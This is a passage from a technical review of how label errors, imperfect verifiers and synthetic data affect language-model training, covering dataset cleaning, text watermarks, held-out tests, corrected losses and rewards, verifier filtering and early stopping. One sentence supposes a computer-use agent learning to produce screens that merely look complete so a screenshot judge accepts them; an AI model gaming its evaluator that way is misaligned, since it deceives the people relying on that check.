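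The method assumes that a model trained on clean data would give flipped pairs a probability near zero. This assumption is doubtful for close comparisons, where the better response might win only 55% of the time. The method fails completely when raters share a bias. If 70% of raters prefer confident wrong answers, the model learns that preference and gives the lowest probability to pairs in which the rater chose correctly.

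### Does cleaning improve the trained model?

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. The methods used GPT-4o, reward models or simple rules to choose suspect or low-quality pairs, then removed them or flipped their labels. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each version and used a separate reward model to score the resulting models' answers. The table shows the average scores for seven of the methods.

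| Cleaning method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models reject the label: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models reject the label: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models reject the label: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o rejects the label: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
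| GPT-4o rejects the label: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest gaps between reward scores: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Across all 13 methods, cleaning raised the score in only 22 of 52 cases. Only one method, which removed pairs when a majority of six reward models rejected the label, raised the score on every dataset. With other training algorithms, that method raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset.

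Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. Yeh and Li examined 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the label cannot help with a pair like that, but removing it can.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they cannot calculate how many bad labels each method found or how many good ones it flagged, because nobody knows which of the benchmark's original labels are wrong. One result also suggests that correcting labels does not fully explain the changes in score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that most reward models rejected raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, but removing only the pairs that all six rejected, which should include the clearest errors, lowered it to 3.27. This might be due to large random differences between training runs, or the removals may have changed the mix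 of prompts.

If the scoring model shares a bias with the six models that selected the data, cleaning will strengthen the bias and the score will still rise.

### Recognising synthetic text

Developers may want to find model-written text in their training data to check it or limit its share. The best evidence is a provenance record, which lists when a text was created, the model that wrote it and the source it was based on. Developers can keep such records for their own synthetic data, but most web pages have none, and people often copy text without its record.

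A watermark makes synthetic text detectable by changing which words the generator tends to choose. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the generator slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time, so the chance that it would do so for at least 132 of 200 tokens is below one in 100,000. For at least 33 of 50 tokens, the same proportion, the chance is about 1.6%, so short texts are harder to identify. Detection also requires the key and a generator that used it, and rewriting the text with another model can remove the watermark.

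Classifiers can detect AI-written text from its style, without the author's cooperation. The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 1% on such pages. Its miss rate is harder to establish because the origin of most web pages is unknown. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written pages. About 91% of the pages it flags would then be AI-written if 10% of all pages are, but fewer than half would be if only 1% of all pages are.

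None of these methods checks whether a text is true, so a filter that removes synthetic text will keep misconceptions that people wrote.

### Test questions that played no part in training

To detect lost accuracy, a developer needs held-out questions with independently checked answers. These questions should not be used to clean the data or choose between versions of the model, and the training set should not contain near-copies of them. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test documents in RVL-CDIP had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

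A test set can also share accidental clues with the training data. The RVL-CDIP documents come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and most carry a stamped identification code. A classifier that saw only features of these codes identified the document type 69% of the time, and a leading model lost 11 points of accuracy without the codes. Models that used only images lost 16 to 28 points on documents from other sources, a drop that could not be detected with the original test set.

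The starting model should answer the same questions as the updated model, so that the developer can compare them question by question. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the update causes 60 new errors and corrects 40 old ones. The net loss is 20 questions, or 2 percentage points. If new errors and corrections were equally likely, chance would typically produce a net change of about √100 = 10 questions, so this is moderate evidence of a decline. With 25 new errors and 5 corrections, the net loss would be the same but the evidence much stronger, because the typical chance difference would be only 5 or 6 questions. Reading the questions with new errors may also show what they have in common.

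### Why a flat average can hide a loss

An overall score weights each kind of question by how common it is, so a small gain on common questions can cancel a large loss on rare ones. The numbers here are invented:

| Kind of question | Share of the test | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| Rare | 5% | 60% | 22% |
| All | 100% | 79% | 79% |

This developer needs a separate score for the rare questions, and enough rare questions to make that score reliable. A random test of 1,000 questions contains only about 50 rare ones, and at 60% accuracy the standard error is about 7 points. With 400 rare questions, the standard error would be about 2.4 points. The developer can write these extra questions and still calculate a fair overall score by giving the rare group a weight of 5%.

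Label error rates can help a developer decide which groups to test. In RVL-CDIP, 1.5% of the labels for résumés and 31.3% of those for letters were wrong, so the overall error rate of 10.5% is far from the rate for either class. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer who tests 20 unchanged groups should expect about one apparent change, and should check it with new questions.

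Pass@k for large k can detect another loss that average accuracy does not show. For example, a model retrained on its own answers may keep its average accuracy but no longer find some right answers at all. The measure works poorly for multiple-choice questions, because eight independent guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time.

Calibration also needs to be checked separately, because it can worsen while accuracy stays level. But the results of Sumit and colleagues suggest that calibration is not a dependable early warning of lost accuracy. All these measures depend on the answer key. If the key contains the same misconception as the training data, a model that has learned it will look both accurate and well calibrated.

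### Adding known errors on purpose

A developer can measure how sensitive training is to errors by retraining on copies of the data with, say, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels flipped. If accuracy falls steeply, the errors already in the data probably do harm too. Those existing errors affect the scale, as in Wu's experiment with flipped labels. Each setting also needs several runs because the loss can be small. Wu's reward model lost only 0.9 points with 10% of its labels flipped, and if scores typically vary by half a point between runs, the difference between two averages of three runs is still uncertain by about 0.4 points.

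A flat curve is reassuring only about random errors. To test for systematic errors, the developer can plant errors that follow a pattern in an experimental copy of the data, for example by giving 200 questions about drug doses the same kind of wrong answer. The share of planted errors that the detector flags estimates the share of similar errors it would find in real data. The trained model's score on separate questions about doses shows how much damage the errors do, and its overall score shows whether ordinary monitoring would have detected that damage.

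Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. A developer can only plant mistakes they can think of, and the most persistent real errors may be ones the developer also believes.

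## Methods that limit the loss of accuracy

Developers can rarely find and remove every error in the training data, so some methods change how a model learns from data that still contains errors. These methods differ mainly in what the developer must know beforehand, such as the error rate, who gave each label, or the correct labels for a small sample.

### A loss corrected for a known error rate

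Suppose that each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability e, whatever the question. Let L(y) be the model's loss on the label y, and L(not y) its loss on the opposite label. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues published a way to correct for the flips, which replaces the ordinary loss with

corrected loss for y = [(1 − e) · L(y) − e · L(not y)] / (1 − 2e)

To check that this works, let y be the right label. The dataset contains y with probability 1 − e and the opposite label with probability e, so the expected corrected loss is

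{(1 − e) · [(1 − e)L(y) − eL(not y)] + e · [(1 − e)L(not y) − eL(y)]} / (1 − 2e)

The two L(not y) terms cancel. The L(y) terms add up to [(1 − e)² − e²] · L(y). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, the whole expression reduces to L(y). On average, the model therefore gets the same loss as it would from clean labels.

Individual losses vary more, however. Flipping one label changes its corrected loss by the difference between L(y) and L(not y), divided by 1 − 2e. The variance is therefore

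e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)² · (L(y) − L(not y))²

The first factor is 0.14 at an error rate of 10%, 1.3 at 30%, 25 at 45% and about 625 at 49%. At 50%, the formula divides by zero. The correction thus doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, which still grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². It mainly improves calibration by removing the loss of confidence that random flips cause.

Subtracting a loss also creates a risk of overconfidence. With e = 20%, a model that gives the recorded label a probability of 99% has a corrected loss of about −1.5, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches 100%. A model large enough to memorise every label can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of all of them, including the wrong ones. Overestimating the error rate also rewards overconfidence. If the true rate is 20% and the developer enters 30%, the expected loss becomes 1.25 ·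 L(y) − 0.25 · L(not y).

### The same correction for preferences

Robust DPO (Chowdhury et al., 2024) applies this correction to preference labels, with L(y) as the DPO loss for the recorded choice and L(not y) as the DPO loss for the opposite choice.

Robust DPO gives mislabelled pairs more weight than ordinary DPO does, but it also gives more weight to correctly labelled pairs. Suppose that 20% of labels are flipped and the model gives the better response a probability of 95%. In ordinary DPO, a correctly labelled pair pushes the model towards the recorded choice with a strength of 0.05, and a flipped pair with a strength of 0.95. The average push is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.15 in the wrong direction, so the model's confidence falls. Robust DPO raises the strengths to 0.38 and 1.28. Correct pairs are four times as common, so the average push becomes 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 1.28, or about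 0.05 in the right direction, which is what clean labels would give.

The method works only on average, so it can still fail on a small dataset with several flipped pairs of the same kind. Cao, Xu and colleagues also point out in *RE-PO* (2025) that the developer must know the overall error rate in advance. A single rate is wrong for most pairs if raters err more often on close comparisons than on clear ones.

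### Corrected rewards

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections for a verifier's verdicts. Let b be the share of wrong answers it accepts and f the share of right answers it rejects, so that J = 1 − b − f. The backward correction replaces the verdict, 1 or 0, with

(verdict − b) / J

With b = 10% and f = 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for right answers and exactly 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect verifier. Like the corrected loss, this reward varies more as J approaches zero.

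The forward correction needs only f and doesn't divide by J. It weights accepted answers by f and rejected answers by f − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is zero for right answers and −J for wrong ones, so on average only wrong answers contribute to the training update, which makes them less likely.

Both corrections only shift or rescale the verdicts. Ordinary GRPO cancels these changes because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division. In the backward correction, each answer's advantage is its corrected reward minus the average for the other answers in the group. In the forward correction, the weight is the advantage.

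The benefit of the corrections is less clear. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because a model can't make all answers more likely at once. The average update from uncorrected verdicts therefore already points in the right direction, but is only J times as large. Rad and colleagues' theory implies the same. The corrections can restore the balance between the reward and a KL penalty, and they change how chance and clipping affect training. The forward correction also produces updates from groups in which every answer got the same verdict, whereas ordinary GRPO ignores these groups. A run with uncorrected verdicts but without GRPO's normalisation would show how much of any gain depends on knowing the error rates.

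The forward correction seems to depend little on the exact rate assumed. When the true false-rejection rate was 20%, accuracy hardly changed as Cai and colleagues varied the assumed rate from 10% to 30%. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the rates.

### Estimating the rate through appeals

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-rejection rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random 10% of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, and the language model rechecks 70 of the 700 rejected answers and finds that seven are right. That suggests the checker wrongly rejected about 70 answers in total. Adding the 300 it accepted gives about 370 right answers, so the false-rejection rate is about 19%. A running average smooths the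 estimate across updates.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the "appeals only" column, successful appeals changed the reward, but the researchers applied no correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
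| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain checker. On pass@8, it did better for two models and slightly worse for the other two, so part of the gain comes from the model more reliably finding answers it could already find.

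Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, perhaps because the second verifier also made mistakes. In a check on 500 problems, the rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers inflates the estimated rate. In the example above, the estimate would rise from 19% to about 30% if the second verifier also accepted a tenth of the wrong answers sent to it.

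Cai and colleagues also injected random errors, with b = 10% and f = 20%, to compare the results with a clean baseline, and both corrections came close to it. Uncorrected training also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%, while the score stayed at about 61% with either correction. The drop is surprisingly large for a verifier with J = 0.7, since Rad and colleagues' model improved at the same J and ended only 2.2 points below its clean baseline. Cai and colleagues' uncorrected run may therefore have been unusually unstable, which would make it easy for the corrections to outperform.

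### When the errors depend on the question

A correction that uses one error rate for all questions cannot reverse updates that train the model toward wrong answers. If an answer key is wrong on half of the questions, J is negative for those questions, and dividing their rewards by a positive average J does not change the sign. This explains why the forward correction recovered little accuracy in Zhu and Kang's test with such a key, even when it used the true error rate. If their implementation also kept GRPO's normalisation, the correction would have had no effect on any question.

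Cai and colleagues came closest to testing this when they made the verifier's errors depend on the format of the prompt and the response. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in all formats, but it rejected 5% of right answers in easy formats and 45% in difficult ones, such as decimals. Training with uncorrected rewards lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. J was positive in both the easy formats (0.75) and the difficult ones (0.35), so this test doesn't contradict Zhu and Kang's result.

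In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tested the backward correction on errors from a real judge, a vision-language model that decided from the final screenshot whether an agent had completed its task on a computer. They kept a third of their own 7,560 tasks out of training and used them to measure the judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. Training with corrected rewards raised the average success rate on three benchmarks by 12.6 percentage points, 5.1 points more than training with raw rewards.

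This is more realistic than injected errors, but the measured rates can go out of date. An agent may learn to produce screens that look complete, which would raise the judge's false-acceptance rate, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement during training.

### Estimating an error rate for each comparison

Some methods for preference labels try to avoid assuming that every label has the same error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), introduces flipping-aware DPO, which models a judgment in two stages. A person first forms a preference, which follows the Bradley–Terry model. External factors may then flip the recorded choice, with a probability that depends on the comparison. The method estimates this probability from features relevant to the judgment and fits it together with the model in repeated steps.

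This method targets errors with a visible pattern, such as more frequent mistakes on long or similar responses. However, different explanations can fit the same labels. If raters choose response A 74% of the time, 90% of them may prefer it, with a fifth of the labels flipped, or 74% may prefer it, with no labels flipped. Features can help separate these explanations only if they affect mistakes differently from how they affect quality. If raters sincerely prefer confident wrong answers, the labels can't be used to identify those choices as flips.

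RE-PO, from Cao and colleagues, estimates the reliability of each label from two things: the rater's record and the model's own opinion. Let p be the probability that the model gives the recorded choice, and η the estimated share of the rater's labels that are correct. The probability that this label is correct is then

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training gives the recorded choice a weight of w and the opposite choice a weight of 1 − w. Each rater's η then becomes the average w of their labels, and the two steps repeat. The method resembles Dawid and Skene's but uses the language model as an additional rater, so it doesn't need several people to label the same pair.

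Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 10%. If the rater is right 80% of the time, w is 31%, so training mostly favours the opposite choice. With a rater who is right 95% of the time, w rises to 68%, and training mostly favours the recorded choice. Early in training, when the model gives the two choices similar probabilities, w stays close to η.

Cao and colleagues added their method to four preference-training algorithms, including DPO, and tested them on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The largest gain over the standard versions was 7.0 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark measures a judge's approval rather than factual accuracy.

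The method provably recovers each rater's true reliability, but only if the language model already matches the true preferences perfectly. If most raters share a misconception, the model will learn it and start to disagree with the minority who label correctly. The minority's estimated reliability then falls, and training increasingly reverses their correct labels.

### A small set of trusted labels

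Trusted labels can show how often raters make mistakes, which the ratings alone cannot. Suppose that raters approve 80% of a model's confident medical answers. The raters may have made no mistakes, in which case 80% of the answers are right. But the approval rate would be the same if only 60% were right and the raters approved all of those plus half of the wrong ones. Checking 100 of the answers against an independent source would probably show which is true.

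Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use this idea to train a reward model on labels that call single responses good or bad. For each response, their method estimates the probability μ that raters would reject it if it were good and the probability ν that they would approve it if it were bad. It works as follows:

1. A small network guesses μ and ν for every response with an untrusted label.
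2. The method turns each label, 1 or 0, into an estimate of the true one: (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
3. It pairs these estimates with trusted labels on similar responses in the way that gives the smallest total mismatch. (This pairing technique is called optimal transport.)
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch.
5. It trains the reward model with a corrected loss that uses each response's own μ and ν. If both equal e, this is the corrected loss for random flips.

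The quantity 1 − μ − ν is Youden's index for one kind of response, and the method requires it to be positive. This is a weaker condition than requiring most labels to be right. The condition holds even if raters approve 90% of wrong confident answers, as long as they approve more than 90% of right ones. But if they approve 95% of the right ones, the index is only 0.05, and dividing by it multiplies every error in the estimates by 20.

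Pan and colleagues treated the original labels of three datasets as correct, kept 5% of them as trusted labels, and flipped some of the others with a probability that depended on a reward model's prediction for the response. The table shows R² on clean test labels, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
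|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the flipped labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best method without trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best earlier method with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate error rates made a large difference. CleanRM's lead over methods without trusted labels is smaller, and the trusted labels cannot account for all of it, because the methods differ in other ways. When measured by average absolute error instead, CleanRM was not the best method on any dataset.

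In a test on UltraFeedback, the improvement levelled off when about 60% of the trusted set was used, or roughly 3% of the training data. Even 3% of a large dataset can be thousands of labels, so a reward model trained on the trusted labels alone would be an important comparison.

Pan and colleagues also used their reward models to train Qwen3-8B. Its score on HarmBench, a safety test, was 0.665 with the ordinary reward model, 0.749 with the best earlier method and 0.794 with CleanRM. Pan and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy. CleanRM would fail if the trusted labels contained the raters' misconception or did not cover the topic the raters get wrong.

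### Filtering synthetic data with a verifier

Developers often generate more synthetic text than they need and train only on what a verifier accepts. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study the effects of repeating this cycle of generating, verifying and retraining many times with an imperfect verifier.

One analysis of linear regression uses a verifier that has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a synthetic data point only if the point lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. Removing the other points brings in outside information from the verifier, even if the real data are not used again after the first fit.

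The earlier example of the statistician and her heights shows the effect. The true mean is 170 cm, the known standard deviation is 10 cm, and her first estimate, from 100 people, has a typical error of 1 cm. She now generates unlimited artificial heights, and a verifier keeps only those within 10 cm of its own value for the mean. The average of the accepted heights is about 29% as far from the verifier's value as her estimate was. She uses this average as her new estimate and repeats the process. The table gives her typical error in centimetres.

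| Error in the verifier's belief | First estimate | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2 cm | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.83 | 2.00 |

With the slightly biased verifier, most of the gain comes in the first round. The filter reduces the random error in the estimate from 1 cm to 0.29 cm, but it also adds a bias of 0.35 cm. Later rounds have little random error left to remove, so bias becomes the main source of error. In the long run, filtering helps only if the verifier's belief is closer to the truth than the first estimate was.

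Yi and colleagues prove both parts of this pattern for regression. After one round, the squared error has three parts: chance variation in the synthetic sample, what remains of the first model's random error, and the squared bias from the verifier. Over many rounds, the estimate converges on the verifier's belief if the number of accepted samples per round keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final value.

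A filter can also remove true but unusual cases. In the first round, the accepted heights have a standard deviation of only 5.4 cm. If the statistician also estimated the spread from them, she would greatly underestimate how many people are very tall or very short.

### Tests on regression, images and summaries

In a simulated regression with eight coefficients, Yi and colleagues fitted a model to 100 real data points and then refitted it to 800 synthetic ones that a verifier had accepted. The results closely matched the theory, with accuracy improving when the verifier's bias was small and declining when it was large. In a second simulation, the sample grew from 100 to 5,500 over 60 rounds. When the verifier was biased, the model converged on the verifier's belief. With an unbiased verifier, the model consistently did better than it did without a filter.

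The researchers next trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, selected the most realistic 10% of generated images for each digit, and the generator retrained on those for 40 rounds. The researchers measured quality with FID, a score that is lower when a set of generated images is more similar to real ones. The best retrained generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Quality declined severely when the generator retrained on unfiltered images.

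The best verifier was trained on all 60,000 real images, so the generator indirectly learned from far more than its own 500. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to an earlier plateau or even a decline. This fits the theory and means that filtering is most useful when the verifier has information that the generator lacks.

For the last test, they fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of the XSUM dataset of news articles and summaries. The model then summarised the training articles, and each round it retrained on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its score on test articles rose over the first few of 15 rounds and then levelled off. Without this filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

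The summarisation test doesn't show the effect of a fallible verifier, because the filter used the human summaries as an answer key. A developer who had those summaries could train on them directly. The score counts words shared with the human summary, so a summary with one wrong name or number could still score well.

### Gradual and sudden effects of an imperfect verifier

Yi and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, who analysed a classification problem in which the synthetic labels had independent random errors. Feng's team found that the model jumped suddenly from complete failure to perfect accuracy as verification improved.

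Angluin and Laird's result suggests that such a jump occurs when a small change in the verifier moves the error rate of the accepted labels across one half. Suppose that 40% of synthetic labels are right and a verifier accepts 80% of those. If it accepts 50% of the wrong ones, about 52% of the accepted labels are right, and a learner with unlimited data can find the correct rule. If it accepts 55% of the wrong ones, only 49% of the accepted labels are right, and the learner finds the opposite rule.

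In Yi and colleagues' model, the verifier's errors are all biased towards its own belief, so more data cannot cancel them out, and accuracy changes gradually with the size of the bias. Language-model judges probably make both random errors and systematic errors like these. A developer who assumes that all the errors are random will overestimate how much generating more data improves accuracy.

*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, by Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), proposes training a network to act as the filter. The paper claims that this makes errors vanish even if the amount of data per round stays constant. But its proof assumes that the random error added in each round shrinks to zero, which normally requires the amount of data to grow. The filter also learns from examples that a person or a model has marked as good, so, like any other verifier, it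 can be biased if those examples are.

### Keeping real data and choosing a mixture

Developers who train repeatedly should keep the original data and add to it, since the proofs on accumulating data show that this usually prevents errors from growing without limit. They should store dated copies of human text separately from synthetic text. They also need fresh human text, checked for errors, in every round. Without it, the model cannot learn about new events and its accuracy may level off.

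No single share of synthetic data is best. Suppose that an estimate from real data has a random error with variance V, and that unlimited synthetic data give an estimate with a fixed bias B. A weighted average of the two has the smallest expected squared error when the synthetic estimate gets a weight of

V / (V + B²)

With 100 real heights, V is 1, and the best weight for a synthetic source with a bias of 2 cm is 20%. This reduces the typical error from 1 cm to 0.89 cm. With 10,000 real heights, V is 0.01 and the best weight falls to 0.25%. A mixture that improves accuracy when a developer has little real data can therefore reduce it when the developer has much more.

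Rephrased web pages can make up a larger share of the training data, as Kang and colleagues' figure of about 30% suggests, because their facts come from human text. To find a suitable share, a developer can train small models on the same real data and add a different amount of synthetic text for each. If the synthetic text replaced real text instead, the developer couldn't separate the effect of adding one from the effect of losing the other. The developer should test the models on factual questions, including rare ones, and repeat the comparison at a larger scale, since the best share can change with size.

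### Stopping early

Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. If the wrong labels are scattered, stopping training at the right time can let the model learn the patterns but few of the errors. Co-teaching also uses this tendency, but does not require stopping early. Two networks train together, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to train on. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, co-teaching raised R² on HelpSteer from −0.187 to 0.006, and by about 0.02 to 0.03 on the other two datasets.

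Stopping training early mainly reduces accuracy on rare cases. In a simple linear model that learns each pattern at a speed proportional to how often it appears, by the time a pattern in 5% of examples is 99% learned, a pattern in 0.1% is only about 9% learned. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues' model would have missed most of the unfamiliar facts if training had stopped when its accuracy on familiar ones peaked.

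Developers also need a reliable way to decide when to stop training. Pan and colleagues used early stopping for every method they compared, but they chose the stopping point using validation labels with the same kind of errors as the training labels. Even with early stopping, the model trained in the ordinary way had an R² below zero on HelpSteer. A small set of questions with trusted labels would be a better guide.

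Stopping training at the best point may recover only part of the lost accuracy. With Plesner and colleagues' smaller verifier, stopping at peak accuracy would have saved about five points but left the model about 18 points below the clean baseline. Early stopping helps even less with systematic errors, because the model can learn a simple wrong rule as early as a right one.

### Staying close to the starting model

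A KL penalty limits how far training can move a model, whether the reward is right or wrong. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering each two-option question correctly. The reward favours the right answer by one point on 80% of the questions and the wrong answer by one point on the rest. The table uses the formula from Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which a larger β means a weaker penalty.

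| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy where the reward is right | Accuracy where the reward is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| So strong that nothing changes | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Moderate (β = 1) | 94% | 68% | 89% |
| Weak (β = 3) | 99% | 22% | 84% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A moderate penalty gives the best overall result here, but accuracy on the wrongly rewarded questions has already fallen by 17 points. If every question had correct rewards, the same penalty would limit accuracy to 94% when it could have reached 100%.

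The evidence on such penalties is mixed. A stronger penalty did not help against Gao and colleagues' flipped preference labels. It protected Ye and colleagues' model from an unreliable judge, but it also preserved errors copied from the teacher, so they turned to iterative label refinement. The benefit of a penalty also depends on how accurate the reference model is. The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used protected facts the model had already learned, and it would protect a misconception in the same way.
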